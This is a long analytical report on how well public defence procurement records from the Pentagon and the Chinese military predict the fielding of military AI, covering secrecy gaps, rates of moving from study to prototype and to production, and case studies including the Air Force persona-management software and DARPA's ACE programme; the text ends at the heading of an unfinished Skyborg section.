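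Less is public about work done under other transaction agreements. The Pentagon signs many of them with a consortium, a group of companies and universities that usually pay a small fee to join, with a management firm to handle the paperwork. A Pentagon office sends its request to the firm, which passes the full text to members, often through a password-protected site. Outsiders may see a short summary or nothing. When the office picks a winner, the public contract record usually names the management firm as the recipient, so a search for the company writing the software may find nothing. If the prototype works, the office can often award a production contract without another competition. A system can therefore reach production without any public solicitation that describes it.

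Gaps in the public record probably affect AI more than trucks or ammunition. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its standard contracts, and they preferred negotiable agreements with quick awards and room to change the product along the way. Other transaction agreements come closest to that, and Bowne wants the Pentagon to use them better. If it does, analysts will see less of what it asks AI firms to build.

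Contract records are also published late. The Pentagon announces large awards the same day it makes them, but withholds its detailed contract data for 90 days for security reasons. On 5 December 2026, an analyst using that data could see nothing signed after about 6 September. The missing weeks include the end of September, when offices rush to commit money before the fiscal year closes, so the record of fiscal 2026 won't be complete until the end of December at the earliest. Because of this delay, a chart that runs up to the present will always seem to show demand falling sharply in its last quarter.

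Budget details can also come late. The Trump administration sent Congress its fiscal 2026 request in early June 2025. GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025) reports that the Pentagon withheld all but the most basic details of its $66 billion request for information technology and cyber operations until about September, a few weeks before the fiscal year began. That part of the budget is likely to include a lot of AI software. The public gets only a single figure for the Military Intelligence Program. Newsroom America (2026) carried the 2026 figure, $30.9 billion, on 30 October, a month after the fiscal year had ended.

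### What Chinese buyers keep off the open sites

The PLA buys most of its major weapons from a few state-owned arms groups, generally by negotiating with one supplier. An open tender would serve little purpose when only one company can build the weapon, and it would reveal the design. Units do post sole-source notices for smaller goods, naming the supplier and explaining why no other will do. These notices are good evidence because the buyer has already chosen, but they seldom concern major weapons.

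The PLA has a procurement channel for sensitive goods that several firms could supply, and only cleared companies can read it in full. About a quarter of the records in CSET's 2020 collection were confidential or secret, which gives a rough measure of this channel. The hidden share of all purchases must be larger, because the collection omits purchases that never produced a notice.

Public notices sometimes go offline, as the RFPs behind CSET's 2026 study have. Foreign readers also have trouble reaching Chinese government websites in general. Brussee (2026) measured this problem in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*. In November 2025 he tried to open all 13,508 official government sites through home internet connections in 14 places, with Shanghai as the baseline, and gave each site three attempts of 15 seconds.

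| Connection from | Sites that opened |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa (best of the rest) | 49.7% |
| Netherlands (worst) | 46.7% |

An analyst in the Netherlands could reach about half the Chinese government sites that worked in Shanghai. Most of the failures were probably not deliberate. Between 38 and 40 per cent of requests from outside the mainland timed out, and when Brussee traced one, it bounced between servers inside China until it expired. He puts deliberate blocking at roughly 10 per cent of sites. The blocking is inconsistent because local officials choose their own methods. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has done so since September 2023.

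These figures cover civilian government sites, so they are only a stand-in for PLA procurement pages, which could be easier or harder to reach. They may also be out of date. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reports that the websites of several ministries and the Central Party School had become unreachable from many foreign locations by June 2026. The article comes from *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, but anyone with an internet connection inside China can check the claim.

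Blocking also makes it harder to find out who owns the companies that win contracts. In 2022 and 2023 foreign users lost access to Qichacha, a large company database, and a notice on another, Aiqicha, says it doesn't support access from outside mainland China. Without such databases an analyst can't easily tell whether a supplier is a private firm or a subsidiary of a state arms group, which McFaul and colleagues needed to know to rank the PLA's suppliers.

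Evidence of fielding is shrinking too. Morris (2026) notes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the PLA has withdrawn foreign access to its navy and air force newspapers, and that rules issued in February 2025 forbid people to post undisclosed details of weapons tests or of units' organisation and combat capabilities. Analysts who once learned from a service newspaper that a brigade had received new drones may no longer find out, so a fall in confirmed fieldings after about 2022 could reflect lost sources more than slower adoption. Chinese social media accounts replace some of the lost information, and Morris rates them among the best current sources on new equipment.

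### Rigged bids

Some of the records that remain public are misleading for reasons unrelated to foreign readers. On 9 November 2025 the PLA's Central Theater Command punished five research institutions for "manipulating bids" and passing on improper benefits, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025). It banned the Beijing Institute of Technology permanently, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute for three years, and Beijing Jiaotong University for two. The first three are among the "Seven Sons of National Defense", the universities closest to China's arms industry. The projects involved simulation modules and "data-intelligence correlation algorithms", which a CSET-style count would very probably classify as AI.

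By 12 November the five announcements had disappeared from the procurement site's list of such notices, though a search on the site still found the individual notices. NTD, an outlet allied with *The Epoch Times*, suggests that the PLA feared embarrassment, which is plausible but only a guess. Because notices can be delisted in this way, an analyst who checks a listing page once a week can miss some altogether.

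Chinese tender rules generally require at least three bidders, which gives a favoured supplier a reason to recruit two others to lose on purpose. The number of bidders is therefore a weaker sign of real interest than it was for the Defense Intelligence Agency's call. A rigged tender may also be cancelled and announced again, so counting notices can overstate the number of projects. The bans can instead lower counts, and if universities win fewer AI awards in 2026, part of the reason will be that some of the strongest are barred from bidding.

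When suppliers rig bids, the request itself is still real, because a unit wanted to buy what they were bidding to supply. Corruption among buyers is more worrying, because an officer can invent a need in order to pay a friend. The PLA's corruption cases have reached buyers, including Li Shangfu, who ran equipment procurement for years and was removed as defence minister in 2023. Nobody outside the PLA can say what share of its AI requests were invented this way.

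### Hiding, exaggerating and planting

States know that foreign analysts read these documents, so they could hide requests, exaggerate them or publish requests for things they don't intend to buy. The evidence for hiding is by far the strongest.

In 2018 an article on the website of China's state secrets administration warned that foreign intelligence services and groups such as Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, could combine harmless documents into something sensitive. In 2022 the State Council told officials to guard against leaks through "data aggregation" when they publish government information. Inspectors can fail a local government's website for leaking secrets, but their criteria don't require it to open from abroad, so the officials who run it have more reason to block foreign visitors than to admit them. Brussee calls the link between these worries and the blocking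 circumstantial. At least one blocked site gives the risk of cyberattacks on the site as its reason instead. After a 2022 United Nations report used official websites as evidence on Xinjiang, Chinese authorities took down several of the sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts.

Defence agencies certainly exaggerate, but mostly for domestic reasons. Offices relabel projects as AI to win money, and the Pentagon publishes some notices to encourage firms to invest. Either practice could also impress a rival, and officials may welcome that, but it is hard to show that they wrote a particular notice with Beijing or Moscow in mind.

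There appears to be no well-documented public case of a state planting a procurement notice to deceive foreign analysts. In the early 1980s, however, the Pentagon planned to blow up a target missile if an interceptor passed close without hitting it, so that Soviet observers would record a success. GAO confirmed the plan in 1994, though it found that the deception hadn't affected the one successful test. That plan involved a single, tightly controlled event, whereas a fake tender would draw real bids from the state's own companies, which officials would have to evaluate or explain ignoring. A false budget line would also mislead the legislature. Outsiders can also deceive themselves, as aviation enthusiasts may have done with a 1980s budget line called "Aurora".

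If officials do plant requests, they will probably choose documents that take almost no money or effort to issue, such as RFIs. An analyst who already gives little weight to notices with no money or user behind them has some protection against this. Beijing works hard to keep foreigners out of its documents, which also suggests that it doesn't think they are mostly misleading.

### Which way the gap pushes a forecast

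Open notices over-represent small, commercial and experimental purchases. A unit can advertise openly for a chatbot or a few quadcopters because many firms sell them and the request reveals little, but it has far more reason to use a cleared channel when it wants software to guide missiles. The average published Chinese AI award is worth about $256,000, which could mean that the PLA is only experimenting, or that it is experimenting in public and buying at scale in secret.

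The effect of secrecy on a forecast depends on whether the state hides requests at random. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the systems a state fields began with a written request, compared with 30 per cent of those it never fields. If every request were public, finding one would multiply the odds by 3 and raise a 20 per cent forecast to 43 per cent. If the state hid half its requests at random, finding a public one would still multiply the odds by 3, because hiding would halve both percentages.

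If the state hides 60 per cent of the requests that lead to fielding and only 20 per cent of the others, the chance of seeing a request is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for systems it fields and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for those it doesn't. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, so the same notice raises the forecast only to 27 per cent. For sensitive capabilities, a visible request therefore deserves less weight than its wording suggests, and a missing one should hardly lower the forecast. Both corrections can be small for office software and logistics, where armed forces have less to hide.

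Secrecy also distorts lead times. The Air Force had been operating the F-117 stealth aircraft for five years when the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988. The lead time measured from that announcement is minus five years. Leaving out such cases makes public documents look more reliable as early warning than they are.

### Stating the visible share as a range

A single percentage would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A usable range takes five steps:

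1. Pick one state, one buyer and one kind of document.
2. Find the secret share of that buyer's money or records.
3. Make a low and a high guess at how much of the secret part concerns AI, relative to the open part. Half as much and twice as much are reasonable when nobody knows.
4. Multiply by the share of open documents that the analyst can actually find and read, given locked files, closed consortia, blocked sites, deletions and the 90-day delay.
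5. Publish both ends of the range together with the guesses.

For steps 2 and 3 the sum is:

visible share = open ÷ (open + secret × relative AI share)

Of the Pentagon's discretionary research request, 73 per cent is open and 27 per cent is secret. If AI's share of the secret part is half its share of the open part, the public record shows 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.135), or about 85 per cent, of AI funding. If AI's share of the secret part is twice as large as its share of the open part, the public record shows 58 per cent. The same calculation for the Army gives 95 to 99 per cent. Both ranges assume that every open budget line shows whether it funds AI, so vague titles would lower them.

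The Chinese estimate needs more guesswork. About 75 per cent of the records in CSET's 2020 collection were open. An analyst who saves notices as they appear might keep nearly all of those, while one who searches later from Europe might find half of them. Nobody outside China knows what share of purchases produce any notice, so the range of 30 to 70 per cent used here is a guess. Multiplying the low figures together suggests that an analyst would see 11 per cent of purchases, and multiplying the high ones suggests 53 per cent.

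The last column below shows how a search that finds nothing should change a 20 per cent forecast, using the invented percentages from the previous example and assuming that secrecy is random.

| Documents | Visible share | Forecast after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US Army research budget | 95–99% | 4–5% |
| Whole Pentagon research budget | 58–85% | 7–13% |
| PLA procurement notices | 11–53% | 13–19% |

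An analyst can narrow the Chinese range by working backwards from the PLA's September 2025 parade in Beijing, where it displayed new weapons. The analyst would count how many of the uncrewed systems shown there had an open notice in archives saved before the parade. This would replace the weakest guess with a measured rate, at least for equipment that Beijing was willing to show.

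## How often and how fast requests become fielded systems

Nobody publishes the share of defence requests that become working equipment in military units. The available rates each cover one step, such as the move from a study to a prototype, and nearly all come from the United States. An analyst who wants a starting probability for an AI request has to use one of these rates and judge how well it applies.

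The same success rate can mean very different things. Some offices count only completed projects, which leaves out those stopped early. Some researchers count a later contract as a success even if no unit ever used the product. Others track the company instead of the product, so a firm that studied rockets and later sold radios to the Pentagon counts as a success.

### From study to prototype

The small-business research programme (SBIR) is the best-documented source of early requests, because a public database lists its awards. From fiscal 2012 to 2023 the Pentagon made 21,219 Phase I awards, for feasibility studies, and 13,484 Phase II awards, mostly for prototypes, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). The number of Phase II awards was therefore 64 per cent of the number of Phase I awards. For 1992 to 2005 it was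 45 per cent, based on counts in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program at the Department of Defense* (2009).

Dividing Phase II awards by Phase I awards gives an unreliable conversion rate, so the large improvement it suggests may not be real. Some firms now go straight to Phase II, and one project can win two Phase II awards, so the Phase II total includes awards that don't represent a Phase I study moving forward. The National Academies committee avoided this problem by comparing project abstracts to match each Phase II award to its own Phase I study. It followed studies funded from 2012 to 2020 and gave them until 2023 to progress.

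Up to 2018, about half of Phase I studies led to a Phase II award. The rate was 45 to 50 per cent for most firms and about 60 per cent for firms that had won more than 50 Phase I awards in the previous five years, which took 13 per cent of the awards. For studies funded in 2020, the rates were below 30 per cent for most firms and about 40 per cent for the frequent winners.

The committee suggests the pandemic, backlogs, tougher competition and changed priorities as possible reasons, and notes that some projects may have needed more time. The Air Force's open topics probably also contributed. From 2018 the service made many small Phase I awards to firms new to the programme, and it is unlikely to have expected half of them to continue. A forecaster assessing a 2026 topic could reasonably use a range of 30 to 50 per cent per award until newer figures appear.

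A topic is more likely to lead to a prototype than any single firm's project is, because an agency can fund several firms to study the same problem. If it funds three and each has a 30 per cent chance of a Phase II award, the chance that at least one wins an award is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This assumes the three outcomes are independent, which isn't quite true, since an office that loses interest will probably drop all three.

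A Navy topic is probably a better sign of fielding than an Air Force one, because the Navy has long used the programme to support its purchasing, while the Air Force has moved towards exploration. But the committee gives no separate conversion rate for each service.

A conventional Air Force study lasts nine months and a Phase II project one to two years, so a prototype takes 21 to 33 months even if the second award follows immediately. The National Academies cite an estimate that it takes about five years and $20 million to bring a component from technology readiness level 3, a laboratory result, to level 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. A normal pair of awards covers at most about a tenth of the $20 million, so the rest has to come from another budget.

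### After the prototype

Phase III, in which a buyer outside the small-business programme pays for the product, is the phase closest to fielding and has the worst data. GAO reported in 2013 that the Pentagon lacked comprehensive data on whether the programme's projects reached users. More than a decade later, the National Academies found that the Pentagon still had no systematic way to track Phase III money. The services define the phase differently, and a contracting officer may mention it only in a contract's description. A product can also reach a unit without leaving any Phase III record, either as part of a larger company's system or after a larger company has bought the firm.

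The committee therefore counted all the other Pentagon money that small-business winners went on to receive, which came to more than four dollars for every dollar awarded under the programme. This is good evidence that the programme brings firms into defence work, but it isn't a conversion rate. One very successful company can raise the average greatly, and the money may have paid for something unrelated to the original topic.

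Officials quote still larger figures. *Reauthorizations accelerate tech for War Department* (Lopez) reports that the head of the Small Business Administration claims a 22-to-one return on the Pentagon's awards, and that the Pentagon's technology chief counts 80,000 awards to 14,000 firms. These figures don't help a forecaster because they don't show how many products reached military units.

The data may improve. The 2026 renewal law requires contracting officers to cite a project's earlier small-business contracts when they report a Phase II or Phase III award, according to GovWin IQ's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized*. If they comply, researchers could calculate a real Phase III rate in the early 2030s, once the first projects under the rule have had time to finish.

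### Open topics compared with conventional ones

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of what an award leads to. It draws on a period when the Air Force ran open topics alongside conventional ones, which ask for a specific technology.

Three officials scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those that scored above a cutoff, which depended on its budget. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. The economists applied this comparison, called a regression discontinuity, to 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. They checked how the firms had fared by January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award.

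| Effect of winning | Open topic | Conventional topic |
|---|---|---|
| Later Pentagon contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not significant |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Large rise, weakly significant |

The 11.4-point estimate is large, given that about 17 per cent of all the firms in the sample, winners and losers, later got a Pentagon contract of this kind. It is imprecise, but it held up under many variations, including one that compared only the two proposals on either side of the line. It was also similar among the 507 firms that had first applied to a conventional topic and then to an open one, which makes it unlikely that the open topics did better only because they attracted better firms.

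SBTC (2022), a trade council of small technology firms, complained that the working paper did not compare the open topics with the successful traditional programme. The later version makes that comparison. Leaving out previous winners could still have biased the comparison against the traditional programme, since the National Academies found that frequent winners were especially likely to get procurement contracts. But Howell and colleagues found similar results when they added repeat applicants and earlier years.

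The National Academies, by contrast, found that small-business award winners of all kinds go on to receive more Pentagon money than other small firms do. Both findings can be true, because firms that win conventional awards may already be good at selling to the Pentagon and would have got the contracts anyway. A conventional award therefore gives a forecaster little evidence about a firm beyond its existing record.

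The study measures the effect of winning an award, so it provides little evidence on whether publishing a topic predicts fielding. A losing bidder or a company that never applied may later fill the need described in a conventional topic. Open topics don't describe a specific need, but an open award to a maker of drone software does raise the chance that some part of the Pentagon will buy from that firm. About half of the later contracts came from services other than the Air Force, so tracking them requires searching the whole department's records.

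The weakest part of the study, for this purpose, is its measure of success. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, describes the effect as a higher chance of "the military adopting the new technology". But the study measured whether the firm received a contract. A chart in the summary counts any contract with the firm worth more than $50,000 within 24 months, and the paper acknowledges that the contract need not concern the same technology.

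In one of the paper's examples, Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a $50,000 study to have led to the larger contract. In the paper's example of a conventional award, a maker of camera mounts won a study award in September 2016 and a $7.5 million contract for its mounts in February 2018. The 17-month gap is more plausible as a lead time, but it ends when the contract was awarded, not when a unit received the mounts.

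### From prototype to production

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys prototypes from commercial firms, has reported that about half of its completed prototypes led to production contracts. That rate excludes unfinished projects. If the unit started 100 projects, finished 60 and sent 30 into production, the reported rate would be 50 per cent, but a forecaster working only from the 100 original notices should expect 30 to reach production. The Skydio drone, one of the unit's successes, took 41 months to get from prototype selection to first delivery.

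Success rates are higher at later stages. GAO reviewed Pentagon programmes that spent about $7.9 billion from fiscal 2010 to 2012 on moving technology from laboratories to users. The programmes reported an average success rate of more than 70 per cent, but they calculated their own rates and most had picked fairly mature technology. A project could also count as a success if it was handed to a weapons programme that later cancelled it. The figure is a reasonable ceiling for a nearly finished product that already has a user, but it is far too high for a research topic.

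There is no reliable transition rate for DARPA programmes. In 2015 GAO tried to calculate one for about 150 programmes that had finished in the previous five years, but gave up because DARPA had recorded their outcomes inconsistently. GAO instead studied ten in detail and found that technologies were helped to move on by demand from the military or industry and by active work with the organisation that would receive them. An analyst can sometimes see both factors from outside, so a DARPA notice that names a military partner deserves more weight than one that doesn't.

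### Major programmes and the ones that die

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major weapons programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability, meaning that some units had the system and could use it, took an average of 132 months from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 had no date for reaching it, or the date was secret.

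The true delay is probably longer than either figure. Six programmes in the portfolio were still working out new dates, so the average leaves them out. Eight others had kept their date for first capability but postponed the tests or production decisions that must come before it. The measured time also begins at the programme's official start, which can be years after the first request for information.

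These averages cover programmes that survived or are still under way. During GAO's latest review, the Army cancelled its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years, and the Navy cancelled an air-launched hypersonic missile and cut a class of frigates from 20 ships to two. The Air Force's acquisition chief also recommended cancelling new ground software for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

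Four out of roughly 108 programmes in a little over a year is 3 or 4 per cent annually. If that rate continued for the 12 years a typical programme needs, about a third would end before delivering anything. But with only four cases, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds.

The Army's own history is worse than that estimate when measured by money. Its 2010 acquisition review, published in 2011, counted 22 major programmes that the service had terminated since 1990. From 2004 the Army had spent $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion a year, or 35 to 45 per cent of its development budget, on programmes it later cancelled. Much of that went to Future Combat Systems, a plan for linked vehicles, sensors and robots. The share of programmes that failed must have been different, so the money figure shouldn't be used as the chance of cancellation. But it does show that a large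 budget line funded for several years can still end with nothing in the field.

Congress and the Pentagon created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes or equipment that can be ready within five years. The route hasn't been reliably faster for the largest programmes. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Eight of those 18 were still on the route, and seven of the eight had not matured their technology. Of the four programmes that entered specifically for rapid fielding, only one had fully moved to production. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on this route and is now expected to reach initial capability 14 years after it started.

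The F-15EX fighter program started with technology at readiness level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. The aircraft was a new version of one already in service, so much less of it was unproven. The comparison suggests that technological maturity predicts speed better than the name of the acquisition route does.

Delivery doesn't guarantee use, either. The Army bought thousands of augmented-reality headsets under its contract with Microsoft, and GAO reported in June 2026 that they were going into storage. A forecaster who counted delivered units would have scored that programme as a success.

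### Requests that promise delivery in months

Probasco and colleagues found that requests for AI from the Chinese military (PLA) often set timelines of three to six months. Compared with the American average of 132 months, that makes the PLA look more than 20 times as fast.

The comparison is misleading because the Chinese figure comes from what buyers asked for, mostly in what look like small trials, while the American figure measures how long large programmes took to equip units. A fairer American comparison would be an open-topic study, which lasts three months and costs about $50,000, or the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project, which aims to prepare drone packages for units in 90 days or less. Measured that way, the two countries look similar. The PLA may still be better at turning trials into equipment, but nobody outside China has the data to confirm it.

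The Pentagon now makes comparable promises for larger drone orders. It opened its Drone Dominance programme to companies in December 2025, planning to test small attack drones in February 2026 and take delivery of about 30,000 by July, a lead time of seven months. Firms already made such drones, so the Pentagon mainly had to choose, order and distribute them. It had given Replicator, an earlier programme, up to two years to field thousands of drones, and press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds.

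For drones that already exist, lead times of one to three years are more plausible than 12 years. Promised dates are still poor estimates. If an office has no record of meeting them, it would be sensible to double the interval it announces and to forecast the first delivery separately from the full quantity.

### Do software and AI convert faster?

Software requests probably become fielded systems faster than hardware requests. A software team can release a limited version to a few users and improve it, without first building a factory. Where the computers and networks are already in place, a working tool can reach thousands of people quickly. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has also preferred a separate software pathway with lighter requirements.

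The available figures can't confirm this, partly because of which programmes they include. When a programme for the ground system behind missile-warning satellites moved to the software pathway, GAO dropped it from the annual assessment, as it did a programme for GPS receivers. GAO covers IT programmes in a separate report. The 12-year average therefore describes mostly hardware, and the software projects that remain in it may be the slowest. Howell and colleagues accounted for whether a product was software or hardware, but their main results give no separate rate for software.

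Software that has to control satellites, guide weapons or pass strict security checks can take as long to develop as the hardware around it. The GPS ground system was mainly a software project, yet it spent longer in development than the average major programme takes to deliver, partly because the developers had not incorporated users' feedback and unresolved problems piled up.

AI programmes involve work that ordinary software programmes don't. Lugo and Davis traced an invented AI programme through the planning steps of the software pathway and compared it with an ordinary software programme. They found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing which version of a model produced a result, and deciding when to retrain a model whose performance has drifted. Programme offices have to work these out locally, which probably takes extra time. Because the programme was imaginary,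 there are no delivery times from which to estimate how much.

Without data, it makes sense to split AI requests by what the AI will run on. A stand-alone tool for existing computers could plausibly reach its first users one to three years after the first notice. The timing of an AI feature for a vehicle or sensor already in service depends on that system's upgrade schedule. AI that needs a new aircraft or ship will arrive no sooner than that platform, which on GAO's figures takes about 11 years from programme start. These estimates are judgements, and the last is the best supported.

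### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published a conversion rate for requests for information, AI requests of any kind, or PLA notices. Nor does anyone seem to have followed a set of budget lines from first request to fielding. The lack of a rate for PLA notices matters most, because most large counts of military AI requests cover Chinese ones.

CSET's list of 343 PLA contracts from 2020 could be a starting point for measuring how often and how fast requests become fielded systems. Those contracts are now six years old, long enough for many trials to have led to further orders or fielding. A researcher could look for each product in later orders, unit news and parade footage, and report how many appeared and how long they took.

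Any study of how often and how fast requests become fielded systems would have to include the requests that have not yet led to one. Suppose an analyst follows ten requests for five years, and units receive four of the systems after one, two, three and four years. The average delay among those four is two and a half years, but the other six requests are still waiting, so the typical request takes more than five years, if it is ever met. Survival analysis accounts for this by keeping the unfinished cases in the sample and treating each as having lasted at least as long as the analyst has followed it.

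### Rates and delays by document type

| Document or stage | Share that moves on | Delay | Source and date | How well it transfers to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (RFI) | No published rate | None published | None | Unknown |
| DARPA research announcement | No reliable rate | None published | GAO, 2015 | Poor; look for a named military partner |
| SBIR topic, study to prototype award | About 50% per award to 2018; about 30% for 2020 | 21–33 months to a finished prototype | National Academies, 2026; durations from Howell and colleagues, 2024 | Fair; covers all technologies |
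| SBIR prototype to outside money | No reliable rate | None published | National Academies, 2026 | Unknown |
| Open-topic award to a first-time winner | Raises the chance of a later contract by 11.4 points; sample average about 17% | Checked at least 37 months later | Howell and colleagues, 2024 | Fair for small commercial firms; tracks the firm, not the product |
| Commercial prototype call | About half of *completed* prototypes reach production | 41 months in one drone case | Defense Innovation Unit's own figures, to 2023 | Good for commercial software, but too high for a new notice |
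| Late-stage transfer programme | Over 70%, self-reported | None published | GAO, fiscal 2010–12 | Poor, except for finished products with a user |
| Rapid-fielding programme | 1 of 4 fully in production | Five years intended | GAO, 2026 | Poor; four large programmes |
| Major programme with its own budget lines | Perhaps two-thirds survive, very uncertain | 132 months achieved; 149 expected | GAO, 2026 | Good for AI in new ships and aircraft; poor for stand-alone software |
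| PLA notice for AI | No published rate | 3–6 months requested | Probasco and colleagues, 2026 | Directly about AI, but shows deadlines and not fielding |

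## Cases where procurement documents gave early warning

Three American cases have a long enough public record for an analyst to compare the first document with what followed. They show what a useful early document looks like and how much of the later system an outsider could have worked out from it. In one, the Air Force bought software for running false online identities. The other two concern combat aircraft flown by AI and began as separate requests within three months of each other in 2019.

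### Software for false online personas

On 22 June 2010 a contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida posted a notice titled "Persona Management Software". The office wanted licences for 50 users, each running ten invented people with their own backgrounds and histories. The software had to let one operator play several of them from the same workstation without a sophisticated adversary noticing, and make each persona appear to post from almost anywhere in the world. The remaining items were for hiding the operators, and included internet addresses that changed daily, one server in the United States and eight abroad.

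The Air Force labelled the notice "Sources Sought", but its contents were much closer to an order than to a market survey. It listed six numbered lines with quantities, gave firms six days to reply (later extended to ten), and placed the work in Kabul and Baghdad as well as at MacDill. It also specified eight foreign servers, which an office only surveying the market would have had little reason to do.

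A careful reader could even have guessed the supplier from the brand names. Five of the six lines specified a product from Anonymizer, a privacy company, "or equal". The Air Force gave the contract to Ntrepid, whose chief technology officer had founded Anonymizer, according to Raw Story (2011). Ntrepid did not appear on the government website's list of interested vendors, so the brand names were a better guide than the list. The only line without a brand was the persona software itself, which suggests that the Air Force was less sure it could buy that part off the shelf.

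The award date has to be inferred from the contract number. *Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011), a request for the records, gives that number as FA4814-10-C-0015. The "10" should stand for fiscal 2010, which ended on 30 September. If so, the Air Force signed the contract within 100 days of the first notice.

The notice drew little attention until February 2011, eight months after it was published, when hackers released the internal files of HBGary Federal, one of the firms on the vendor list. A spokesman for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Raw Story that Ntrepid had won $2.76 million and that the contract supported "classified social media activities outside the U.S." Press descriptions of the contract match the notice closely, including the 50 operators, ten personas per operator and nine servers.

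It was much harder to establish whether anyone used the software. According to a *Guardian* report reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), Central Command would not disclose whether the project was operating, though its spokesman said that its online interventions were in languages such as Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto. Mattis (2011), the general then in charge of the command, told senators on 1 March that full funding of Operation Earnest Voice, its information campaign, would support "web engagement". Reporters thought the persona contract belonged to that campaign, but Mattis did not mention the contract. Requests for records produced little. Aaron Swartz, an internet activist, filed one in April 2011 that the Air Force did not acknowledge until August. In 2013 The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, asked about Operation Earnest Voice and was refused on the ground that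 everything was classified.

Good evidence that the US military ran such personas came 12 years after the notice. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts and gave the data to Graphika, a network-analysis company, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes covert campaigns that used invented people and sham news outlets to promote American interests in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Middle East. The earliest covert account it describes began tweeting in October 2017. The report does not say who was responsible, but that November Meta (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military".

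No public evidence connects these accounts to the 2010 contract. Another command or contractor could have run them with different tools. The notice therefore gave early warning of a kind of activity, but the accounts do not prove that Ntrepid's product worked.

The lead time depends on which event counts as evidence:

| From the notice of June 2010 to | Months |
|---|---|
| Contract award (latest likely date) | 3 |
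| Official confirmation of the purchase | 8 |
| First known post by a covert account | 88 |
| Publication of *Unheard Voice* | 146 |

A reader in June 2010 could have been fairly confident that a military buyer was about to get this software, and could have expected its users to work on Iraq and Afghanistan. The later campaigns did cover both countries, but the busiest one targeted Central Asia and posted almost entirely in Russian, which neither the notice nor the languages given in 2011 suggested. Some of the personas also had faces generated by a neural network, using a technique invented after 2010.

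The notice did not show whether the method would work. The average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers.

The Pentagon may since have stopped using fake personas. According to Lawfare, the 2022 findings prompted a review of military information operations on social media, with Central Command among those under scrutiny. DiResta's *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) traced seven newer news sites linked to the Pentagon that seem to attract readers through paid advertising instead. Their main accounts on X had drawn more than 67 million views. A forecaster who predicted more fake personas from the 2010 notice and the 2022 evidence would probably have been wrong.

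### An AI that flies an F-16

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme is a better test of forecasting from a research announcement, because DARPA published the programme's steps in advance. The agency announced an industry day on 6 May 2019 (Jennings, 2019). Two days later, in DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the programme manager said that the algorithms would go from virtual testing to small-scale and then full-scale aircraft. The solicitation, posted on 5 June, had the same sequence.

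Proposals were due on 22 July. HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019) lists the notice with "Odds of Award" of 46 per cent, which presumably concerns contracts and is not an estimate of the chance of fielding.

DARPA held a contest in simulators before testing algorithms in flight. It picked eight teams in October 2019 (DARPA, 2019), and in August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. In early December 2022, 43 months after the industry day was announced, AI software controlled a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Four developers supplied algorithms, including Shield AI, a defence software company, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory.

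The programme had skipped the small-scale aircraft. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the new programme manager said this saved a year or more. The programme could do this because the test aircraft already existed when it began and only needed an upgrade. A forecaster who looked for an available test aircraft in 2019 would have had reason to expect the later steps sooner than the plan implied.

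DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), they included the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one with a human pilot. The public learned of those dogfights only in April 2024, about 59 months after the industry-day announcement and at least half a year after the dogfights themselves.

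A test school flew one research aircraft under close supervision, which was not fielding. The 2019 text should have kept readers from expecting more, because DARPA wrote in it that dogfighting "should be rare in the future" and that the purpose was to get pilots to trust AI. The headline alone would have led a reader to forecast squadrons of robot dogfighters, but the whole page pointed to a demonstration and then a search for somewhere to use the results.

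### The date in the Skyborg request

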